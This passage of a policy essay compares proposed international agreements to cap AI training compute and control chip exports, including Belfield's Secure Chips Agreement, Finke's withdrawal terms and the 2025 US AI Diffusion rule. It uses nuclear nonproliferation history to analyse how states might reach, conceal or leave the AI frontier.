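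Scher and colleagues propose a special arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but which many governments do not recognize as a state. The arrangement would follow the one Taiwan already has for nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts inspection under an agreement with the IAEA and the United States. This approach would give an outsider a lawful place in the system, but only on the terms that apply to ordinary members.

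### Chips for states that pass inspection

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", described as an NPT for AI. It comes closer than the other proposals to a graduation path. A new International AI Agency would set safety and security standards, called safeguards by analogy with the IAEA's, and check whether states met them. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant.

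A state could qualify by regulating its own developers and tracking its chips. Belfield's suggestions for domestic law include notifying the government before a very large training run, protecting the model from theft, reporting on large data centers, and independently testing safety before release. A government can choose to take these steps, and the date it first built a powerful model does not affect whether it qualifies. If a state failed at first but later complied, the members "can reassess" and let it buy.

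That phrase leaves the decision with the members, who would have no stated duty to reassess. The NSG was similarly free when it considered India's membership application. India met or nearly met most of the terms in Grossi's draft and still could not get in. Belfield's proposal would give states a more reliable path if a finding by the agency automatically entitled them to chips.

China is the difficult case. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over export controls and the fear of espionage. Belfield also defends the agreement as fairer to China than the existing export controls, because it offers "a path for loosening this restriction" if China can give verified assurances. Both claims can be true if China could qualify for looser controls without joining the agency. But China would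 then have to accept standards written by its rivals, which is close to India's complaint about the suppliers' rules.

Elsewhere in the paper, Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies pool their most advanced AI training in one joint project with the leading companies. The model is the F-35 fighter program, in which partner countries got tiers of access and contracts according to what they paid. If governments adopted both ideas, passing inspection would entitle a state to buy chips but not to join the project.

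Belfield acknowledges that critics may see the agreement as arrogant and as "an unfair divide" between states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. Belfield names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as large buyers that could resent losing access. Belfield also expects the agreement to encourage smuggling, research into training with less compute, and efforts to make chips domestically, but notes that existing export controls already do this.

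The paper answers in part that the controls will stay in place, so the realistic comparison is between a ban with a way out and a ban without one. The proposal does well on that comparison. The paper also stresses that the proposal would restrict fewer than one in 400,000 chips. But a government that wants frontier capability needs those particular chips, so the low figure is less reassuring to it.

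The penalty for failing to comply is the loss of chip imports, and Belfield proposes no use of force. Losing imports would hurt a state that relied on foreign suppliers, increasingly so as its existing chips aged, but would do little to a state that could make good chips itself. Belfield thought in 2024 that self-sufficiency was "years if not decades away". If that estimate proves wrong, the agreement has no other way to deal with a state that catches up without permission.

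### When an outsider reaches the cap

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, studies how an agreement to limit AI should end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement with a cap on training compute like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft. Some states outside the agreement would have a smaller but real ability to develop advanced AI. If the list of signatories is read literally, those states would include Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and Israel, although Finke expects the signatories to press others to join and thinks all the important states probably would.

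The paper also assumes that members cannot switch off one another's chips. A state that broke the agreement might face sanctions, but the main penalty would be damage to its reputation. Finke thinks governments will want to be able to leave under these conditions, and asks how much notice a departing member should have to give.

To answer this, Finke imagines a non-signatory that has been far behind. It obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap, which would put it roughly level with the leading members, and starts to build a data center for them. The members should have time to stay ahead. The calculation then runs as follows:

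1. The cap is about what one American data center contributes to a leading training run, so the outsider needs one very large data center.
2. The fastest planned construction time for a center on that scale is 12 months, but developers have completed one leading facility in about four.
3. A member that gives notice when construction starts should be free of the cap by the time the outsider can begin training. The notice period should therefore be four months.

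This is fairly short. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28 percent had a shorter notice period.

The margin is thin, because members who noticed the construction two months late would still be bound for two months after the earliest possible opening date. Finke points out that construction could also get faster, and that the calculation would change if members had a reliable way to watch or prevent the buildup. Scher and colleagues' draft requires 12 months' notice, so the outsider could train for about eight months before the first member was free to respond. Their draft relies on stopping the outsider instead, and a departing member would have lost its chips anyway.

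Finke's agreement has no terms for the newcomer itself. The newcomer can sign and accept the same cap, or stay out and keep training, in which case the members may leave and compete with it. This arrangement avoids both the humiliation of a permanent lower class of states and the danger of a bombing campaign, but it also means that one state near the cap could end the limit for everybody by crossing it.

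Without such an outsider, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Some members might still be able to leave. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw, if the old circumstances were essential to its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining duties. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories is one of the more likely ways to meet this test. But drafters who had discussed that possibility would have trouble claiming later that it was unforeseen.

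The agreement would last five years at first. During that time a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any increase in the cap would apply to all parties. But Finke mentions a variation in which only a chosen group of signatories would have to consent to the next phase. That would make agreement easier but would also bring back a privileged class of states.

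### The American rule of January 2025

The United States government published the fourth scheme as a regulation, so it did have to decide where each country belonged. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls American exports, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a license for advanced AI chips worldwide but relaxed the requirement for favored countries. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced private models.

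| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Generally no license needed for companies based there, if they certified that they would follow the rules |
| Middle | About 120 countries, including India and Israel | Small orders without a license; larger ones within a national cap |
| Bottom | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Existing strict controls, with licenses normally refused |

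Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* is the source for the number of countries in the middle group. An ally was not guaranteed a place in the top group. Poland, a member of both NATO and the European Union, was in the middle group.

The national cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much calculation a chip can do. An H100 chip has about 15,800 units, so each middle country could import roughly 50,000 H100s over the three years. Companies that passed a security review had a separate allowance that did not count toward the national cap. Each company's allowance in each country rose from the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027.

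The Bureau estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models, and set the allowance about 12 months behind that estimate. It wanted companies in middle countries to be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier". An Indian company could therefore grow every year without being allowed enough chips in India to catch up. Unlike the NPT, which used a past date to fix membership of the upper class, this rule let the standard advance while keeping the middle group behind the frontier.

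If a government assured the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests, the Bureau could raise its national cap by up to 100 percent, to the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. The country would still have been in the middle group. The Bureau said that governments in the top group had taken measures to stop chips from leaking to others, and that their industries were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies. A government could work toward the first of these, but the second depended largely on how Washington saw the country.

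Because this was a domestic regulation, the United States could have moved India up without facing a foreign veto like China's in the NSG. It could also have reversed that promotion on its own. In May 2025, four months after the rule was issued and just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes a move from broad licensing toward narrower controls based on risk. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* adds that the Bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement.

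The text remained in the regulations for some time. A reprint from that July, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), still lists the top countries, followed by a heading for governments that had earned a higher cap, with no names under it. In June 2026 Crowell & Moring still described the country-based requirements as subject to a policy of non-enforcement.

### How the schemes compare

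The table treats the right to make the rules as a separate class where a text gives it to named states.

| Scheme | Classes of state | How a state changes class | What happens to a state that does not comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | Three: the United States and China as the governing Council, other parties, non-parties; one training cap | Joins to get chips; needs the consent of both Council members for a seat | Loss of chips, sanctions, and cyber or military action as a last resort, inside or outside the agreement |
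| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Three: five states with reserved seats, other parties, non-parties; the same cap | Joins to get chips; can win a two-year seat; needs an amendment for a reserved one | The same |
| Belfield | Two: compliant and non-compliant | Meets the safeguards, after which members can reassess it | No imports of the most advanced chips |
| Finke | Two: signatories and non-signatories | Signs and accepts the cap | Damage to its reputation and perhaps sanctions; if an outsider reaches the cap, members can leave on four months' notice |
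| Bureau of Industry and Security | Three: top, middle and bottom | Could double its cap by giving assurances; top group chosen by Washington | Refusal of export licenses |

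## What would happen if a state reached the AI frontier without a lawful place there

The NPT lets five states keep a weapon that its other members give up. The published AI drafts mostly avoid copying this by setting one cap for everybody. Real negotiators might not manage that, because the states that lead in AI would have to sign and may refuse to stop. They could settle on something like this:

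- A few named states, among them the United States and China, may train models of any size.
- All other parties stay below 10^24 FLOP, the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft, and let inspectors into their larger data centers.
- Parties sell AI chips only to one another.
- A party may leave after giving notice.
- There is no rule for adding a state to the named group.

Some other state might later build a model as good as the best. Governments' options for responding would depend partly on how early they found out.

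### How much warning there would be

Scher and colleagues would let a party keep clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside inspection. Each H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second. At full speed, 16 of them do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years to reach 10^24 operations.

Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 percent of full speed is more realistic for a large cluster. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the cap in 2.9 days.

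The table repeats this calculation for other cluster sizes and for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap. The last column draws mainly on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which examines how small a data center must be before outsiders have trouble finding it.

| H100 chips, at 40% use | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | What outsiders could see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
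| 100 | 10 months | 80 years | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 10 months | Cooling equipment far too large for the building |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | A very large site drawing about 130 megawatts |

Three days is too short for the members to meet, let alone agree on a response. Useful warning has to come earlier, while the state is collecting chips and putting up a building. By Finke's figures, that stage takes 4 to 12 months for a very large center. But a state that already had a large commercial data center would give less warning, because the chips it uses to answer customers' questions can also be used to train a model.

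The cap is also too low for outsiders to enforce by satellite. A site with 1,000 chips could reach the cap in a month, and satellites probably wouldn't detect the site. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 chips, or 10 megawatts. Their evidence is a single study, in which a computer program recognized every data center above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

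Training a frontier model takes longer, which helps. But if the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes ten months to train on 10,000 chips today could be trained in the same time on about 1,100 chips two years from now.

### An outsider announces its model

The first hypothetical state never joined the agreement. It objected to the agreement's two classes of states, as India did in 1968, and it bought its chips before the agreement took effect. A company based there then announces a model as good as the best American one and opens it to customers. The state has broken no promise. Other governments can try the model the same day, so they can't avoid knowing about it the way they avoided knowing about Israel's bomb.

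| Response | What it could achieve | What it would cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silence | Avoids a quarrel | Every capped party sees that only those who signed are paying |
| Denial of chips | Slows the next model | Lost sales, and a stronger reason for the state to make its own chips |
| Sanctions | Makes other states hesitate to follow | Damage to members' own trade, for as long as they keep it up |
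| A named exception | Trades chips for promises on testing, security and exports | Parties that kept to the cap see a holdout do better than they did |
| Admission | Puts the state under the same duties as the leaders | Every named state must agree, including the newcomer's rivals |
| Force | Destroys the data center | Possible war with a state that broke no rule, while copies of the model survive |

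Military force would come too late once a state had trained a frontier model. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, before it had made plutonium for a bomb. A trained model is a set of files, and its owners could have copied it to other countries before an attack. Force could stop a training run only before it finished, when the attackers would know less about what the run was for.

Denying chips to such a state would work slowly. A boycott did little to India's existing reactors because they lasted for decades. AI chips age much faster, so suppliers would gain leverage each year over a state outside the treaty that depended on imported chips, and they could offer it a named exception once it needed new ones.

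Nuclear history suggests that governments would try sanctions, tire of them and then negotiate an exception. If the company that built the model published the weights before governments agreed on the exception, anyone could download the model, and only promises about later models would be worth bargaining for.

### A government has the model and says nothing

Suppose instead that a government trains the model in secret and neither sells nor mentions it. A private company would find this hard because it needs customers to pay for the chips. A government might find it easier than Israel did. Rabin argued in 1968 that a bomb nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, but a government could still get much of the benefit of a secret AI model by using it to find flaws in other countries' software or speed up weapons research.

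The state might be able to hide its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They can't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

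A state could generate power for a secret AI project off the grid, so the project's power supply might not reveal it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, compares the 130 megawatts that 100,000 H100s draw with the output of naval reactors, which can reach the low hundreds of megawatts on some aircraft carriers. Underwater data centers and training spread over many small clusters would also be hard to find, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. The people involved are harder to hide because engineers talk and suppliers keep records, and both studies rely on such sources.

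The most likely situation is that one or two intelligence services suspect the truth and most governments don't. In that situation:

- Silence would be cheap at first. No capped party would have a public grievance, and no government would have to act. But nobody outside the project would test the model or check how well its owner guarded it, and if it caused a disaster, the governments that had known would have to explain why they kept quiet.
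- Suppliers could deny chips discreetly, by refusing licenses without giving the real reason. This might warn the state that someone had noticed.
- Sanctions would need a public accusation. The accused state could deny it, and proof might expose a spy.
- An exception or admission would require the state to declare its chips. Members could offer this privately as an amnesty, at the price of showing other governments that a secret project can pay.
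- Force would need the right address. An attack on the wrong building could kill people and destroy an ordinary company's servers.

Governments might also try a private understanding like the one between Nixon and Meir, under which the state would promise not to announce the model, release it or give it to anyone. Other countries would notice an announcement or a public release, but they might never notice a transfer, since the weights can be sent abroad over the internet.

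If the silent state were a capped party, it would have broken the agreement. The others would then have better legal grounds to act, but they would still need the same proof.

### A member gives notice

The third state signed, accepted the cap and bought chips freely as a member. It now has 100,000 H100s in declared data centers. Its government decides that the cap is holding back the economy and gives notice that it will leave, as the agreement allows.

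This case gives the most warning, because inspectors know where the chips are and how they have been used. Under Finke's four-month notice period, the state could finish a 10^26 run about five months after giving notice. Under the 12-month period in Scher and colleagues' draft, it could finish after about 13 months, if it somehow kept the chips that the draft would require it to surrender.

Members could keep meeting as if nothing had happened, much as NPT members avoided deciding whether North Korea had left, but they would waste those months while the state's engineers went on preparing.

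Denial would be stronger here than in the other two cases. Suppliers would know what the state owned, and they could stop new chips, spare parts and rented computing at once. Recovering chips the state had already paid for would be much harder. Penalizing a lawful exit would make the exit clause worthless, and governments may refuse to sign an agreement they can't leave. Members could instead penalize a state for keeping chips it had acquired under the agreement, provided the agreement included that penalty from the start.

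They could also offer the state an exception or a place in the named group to persuade it to stay. But this would turn notice of withdrawal into a bargaining move. North Korea won a promise of aid after suspending its first notice, and any capped party with good engineers could try the same.

Force would be easier to use than in the other cases, because the inspectors' register of data centers would also serve as a list of targets. Governments would consider that risk when deciding whether to join. Many Iranians already say that NPT membership failed to protect their country's inspected sites.

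The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, a precedent from outside the nuclear field, allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. Japan came to resent the ratio and gave notice in 1934. The limits lapsed two years later, after the notice period that Finke describes. Militarists in Tokyo also wanted a larger navy for their own reasons, but the treaty had no way to revise Japan's rank that the other two powers would accept.

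### Is AI enough like the bomb?

These cases draw heavily on nuclear history, which some experts think is a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object that AI is a general-purpose technology, has no controllable ingredient like plutonium, and gains value gradually. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that companies build AI and anyone can copy it. These objections are mostly right about the technology, but their consequences for a two-class agreement differ.

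A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to weapons grade, so inspectors can tell a peaceful program from a military one. Klyman and Piliero point out that AI has no such dividing line, because the system that helps a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve poison. A compute cap avoids this problem by limiting every large training run, whatever its purpose, but it is a crude rule because it also bans useful models. Capped states would therefore give up much more than NPT members did, and would have a stronger complaint about the states that gave up nothing.

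The critics' best point is probably that AI's value increases gradually. Horowitz and Kahn observe that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even an old, simple weapon changes how others treat that country. With AI, a slightly better model is slightly more useful. No single event in AI development corresponds to a nuclear test, which other countries can detect and a treaty can specify.

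Treaties have limited continuous quantities before. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But a kiloton is as destructive now as it was then, while the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, would let an international agency lower the limit as methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the agency would have to cut a limit of 10^24 operations to about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years to hold capability steady. Sixteen H100 chips could reach the new limit in about nine days.

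A moving frontier would also make it harder to define the named group. A state cannot gain or lose nuclear-weapon status under the NPT, but a state whose AI models matched the best one year could be well behind the next. Drafters would have to decide whether a state that fell behind would lose its place, and whether the same rule would apply to founding members.

AI also moves faster than nuclear diplomacy. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Pakistan first tested a weapon 26 years after Bhutto's decision, and suppliers took 38 months, more than five times the American lead in AI, to turn Bush's promise to India into an exception. States further behind than China would need longer to catch up, but governments could hardly count on having three years to improvise terms for one that did, so it is more important to settle the terms in advance.

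Copying is harder to answer. Klyman and Piliero note that once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop its spread, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little more training. A spy could also steal a model whose owner kept it private. The thief would then have a frontier model without being able to build one, and inspectors would have no training run to find. By contrast, after Khan stole enrichment plans, Pakistan still spent years buying parts and learning to make them work. A stolen model does need chips to run, which partly limits what a thief can do with it. A government could use it on a modest cluster, but would need many more chips to offer it to a whole economy or put thousands of copies to work on research.

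Private companies would also complicate enforcement. In 2023, firms built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, by Klyman and Piliero's count. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) worries that the heads of a few companies can decide alone to release models that others might use to harm millions of people. A government might learn from a company's press release that its country had reached the frontier, which makes a sudden announcement more likely than a long silence. A company in a capped state could also move its training to a country that never signed. Governments could at least agree on who is responsible, since the Outer Space Treaty already makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space.

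The critics would rather regulate how people use AI than who can build it. Horowitz and Kahn favor standards bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero suggest rules of conduct like those in the agreement under which American and Soviet warships kept their distance at sea. Such rules apply to everyone, so a newcomer creates no legal problem. They would not satisfy a government that thinks building the most capable models is itself the danger.

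*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, gives the best general reply to the critics. Hatz finds that the comparison can be useful where the technologies differ, because it helps to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. One work in the review, by Boudreaux and colleagues, looks at the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to see AI proposals that lock in one country's lead the same way, and this political problem would exist whether or not chips resemble uranium.

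### Chips as the means of pressure

Horowitz and Kahn say AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, which they describe as scarce raw materials. This overstates how easy nuclear weapons were to control, since India mined its own uranium and Pakistan learned to copy the equipment that suppliers tried to restrict.

Chips are arguably easier to control. TSMC and ASML are bottlenecks, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today. Despite their doubts, Klyman and Piliero accept that chips, like bomb material, are a finite physical input.

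Horowitz and Kahn are on firmer ground when they say that export controls only buy time. They cite large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expect Chinese firms to learn to make good ones. But export controls also bought time in the nuclear case, and time can be worth having. American policy in 2026 shows how much upkeep chip controls need:

- In January the United States relaxed its policy. For some chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200, officials stopped presuming that they would refuse a license and began to review each case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.
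- In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licenses to supply companies with headquarters in China.
- In mid-November it issued a rule on remote access, because Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries without importing any.

Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the November rule requires overseas data centers to identify who is using their chips if they serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba or some other countries. The rule also adds license requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk that chips will be diverted. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aims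 to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

Nuclear suppliers never had this problem, because centrifuges can't be rented over the internet. In the first invented case, the outsider could rent computing power to train its model in a third country, perhaps one that belonged to the agreement, and have no large data center at home to photograph or attack. Members could stop it only if cloud companies knew their customers and reported them. The November rule is an early attempt at this, but it also burdens five countries because of what other people might do with their chips.

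Chip denial also depends heavily on one government. The same US administration loosened its controls in January and tightened them in November. A state deciding whether to stay below a cap would have to guess American policy several years ahead. The Nuclear Suppliers Group changed its rules much less often, partly because every member had a veto.

### Would a graduation path reward racing?

All three invented states run into the same gap, because the agreement has no graduation path. Adding one might seem the obvious repair, but there is a serious argument against it:

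1. States want what the named group has, which is large training runs and a secure supply of chips.
2. A graduation path would give these rights to a state that reached the frontier.
3. Every capable state would therefore gain a new reason to get there quickly.
4. A race with more entrants is more dangerous, because developers in a hurry neglect safety and any one of them could cause a disaster.
5. So a graduation path would make a disaster more likely.

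The first premise is hard to doubt, and the fourth is plausible. Hatz describes a study of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, which finds that they are especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched. The same study suggests that spending on safety can backfire if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

The second premise is the weak one because it assumes that the path rewards capability. The NPT's drafters set their cutoff date to avoid such a reward, but an AI agreement could set conditions on conduct. It could require a state to open its data centers to inspection, guard its model weights well, submit to independent safety tests and go several years without a training run above the cap. The state would need to get permission before it trained a frontier model, so racing ahead would disqualify it.

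This answers only part of the argument. Even a path based on conduct would put more states at the frontier, and more developers mean more chances of an accident or a theft. A government might also behave well for years to get the chips and then drop its promises. Somebody would have to judge its conduct, and if the named states did so by consensus, a rival could block a well-behaved applicant, as China blocked India in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. States would soon notice, and the path would stop encouraging good behavior.

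### Would the strongest outsiders have no duties?

The case for a graduation path starts from a different expectation about what outsiders will do:

1. Some states outside the named group will reach the frontier whatever the agreement says.
2. Without a graduation path, they can get there only by staying out, cheating or leaving.
3. A state outside the agreement owes it nothing. It need not admit inspectors, test its models or refuse to pass them on.
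4. Those duties matter most for the states with the most capable models.
5. So the agreement would end up binding the states that matter least.

The second premise is true of the two-class agreement imagined here. It is also true of an agreement with the same cap for everybody, but a graduation path would not help there because there would be no privileged group to join.

The third premise is a little too strong, because governments can attach duties to a state without admitting it to a treaty. India accepted such duties in 2008, but that was ten years after its 1998 tests. An AI company outside any agreement could give away a frontier model in an afternoon, so ten years without duties would do far more harm with AI than with nuclear weapons.

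Most of the disagreement depends on the first premise. If chip denial could keep every other state below the frontier for decades, a graduation path would create frontier states that would not otherwise exist, and the argument about racing would be stronger. If two or three states would reach the frontier within several years anyway, it would be better to have them inside the treaty and under inspection.

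Outside the United States and China, nearly every state that might try to reach the frontier depends on imported chips, which favors keeping the list closed for now. But if better methods keep reducing the compute that a given model needs, more states will be able to reach today's frontier with chips they already own. A closed list could therefore work for the first few years of an agreement and then fail. By then, the named states would be used to their privilege, and capped states would have less reason to trust an offer to share it.
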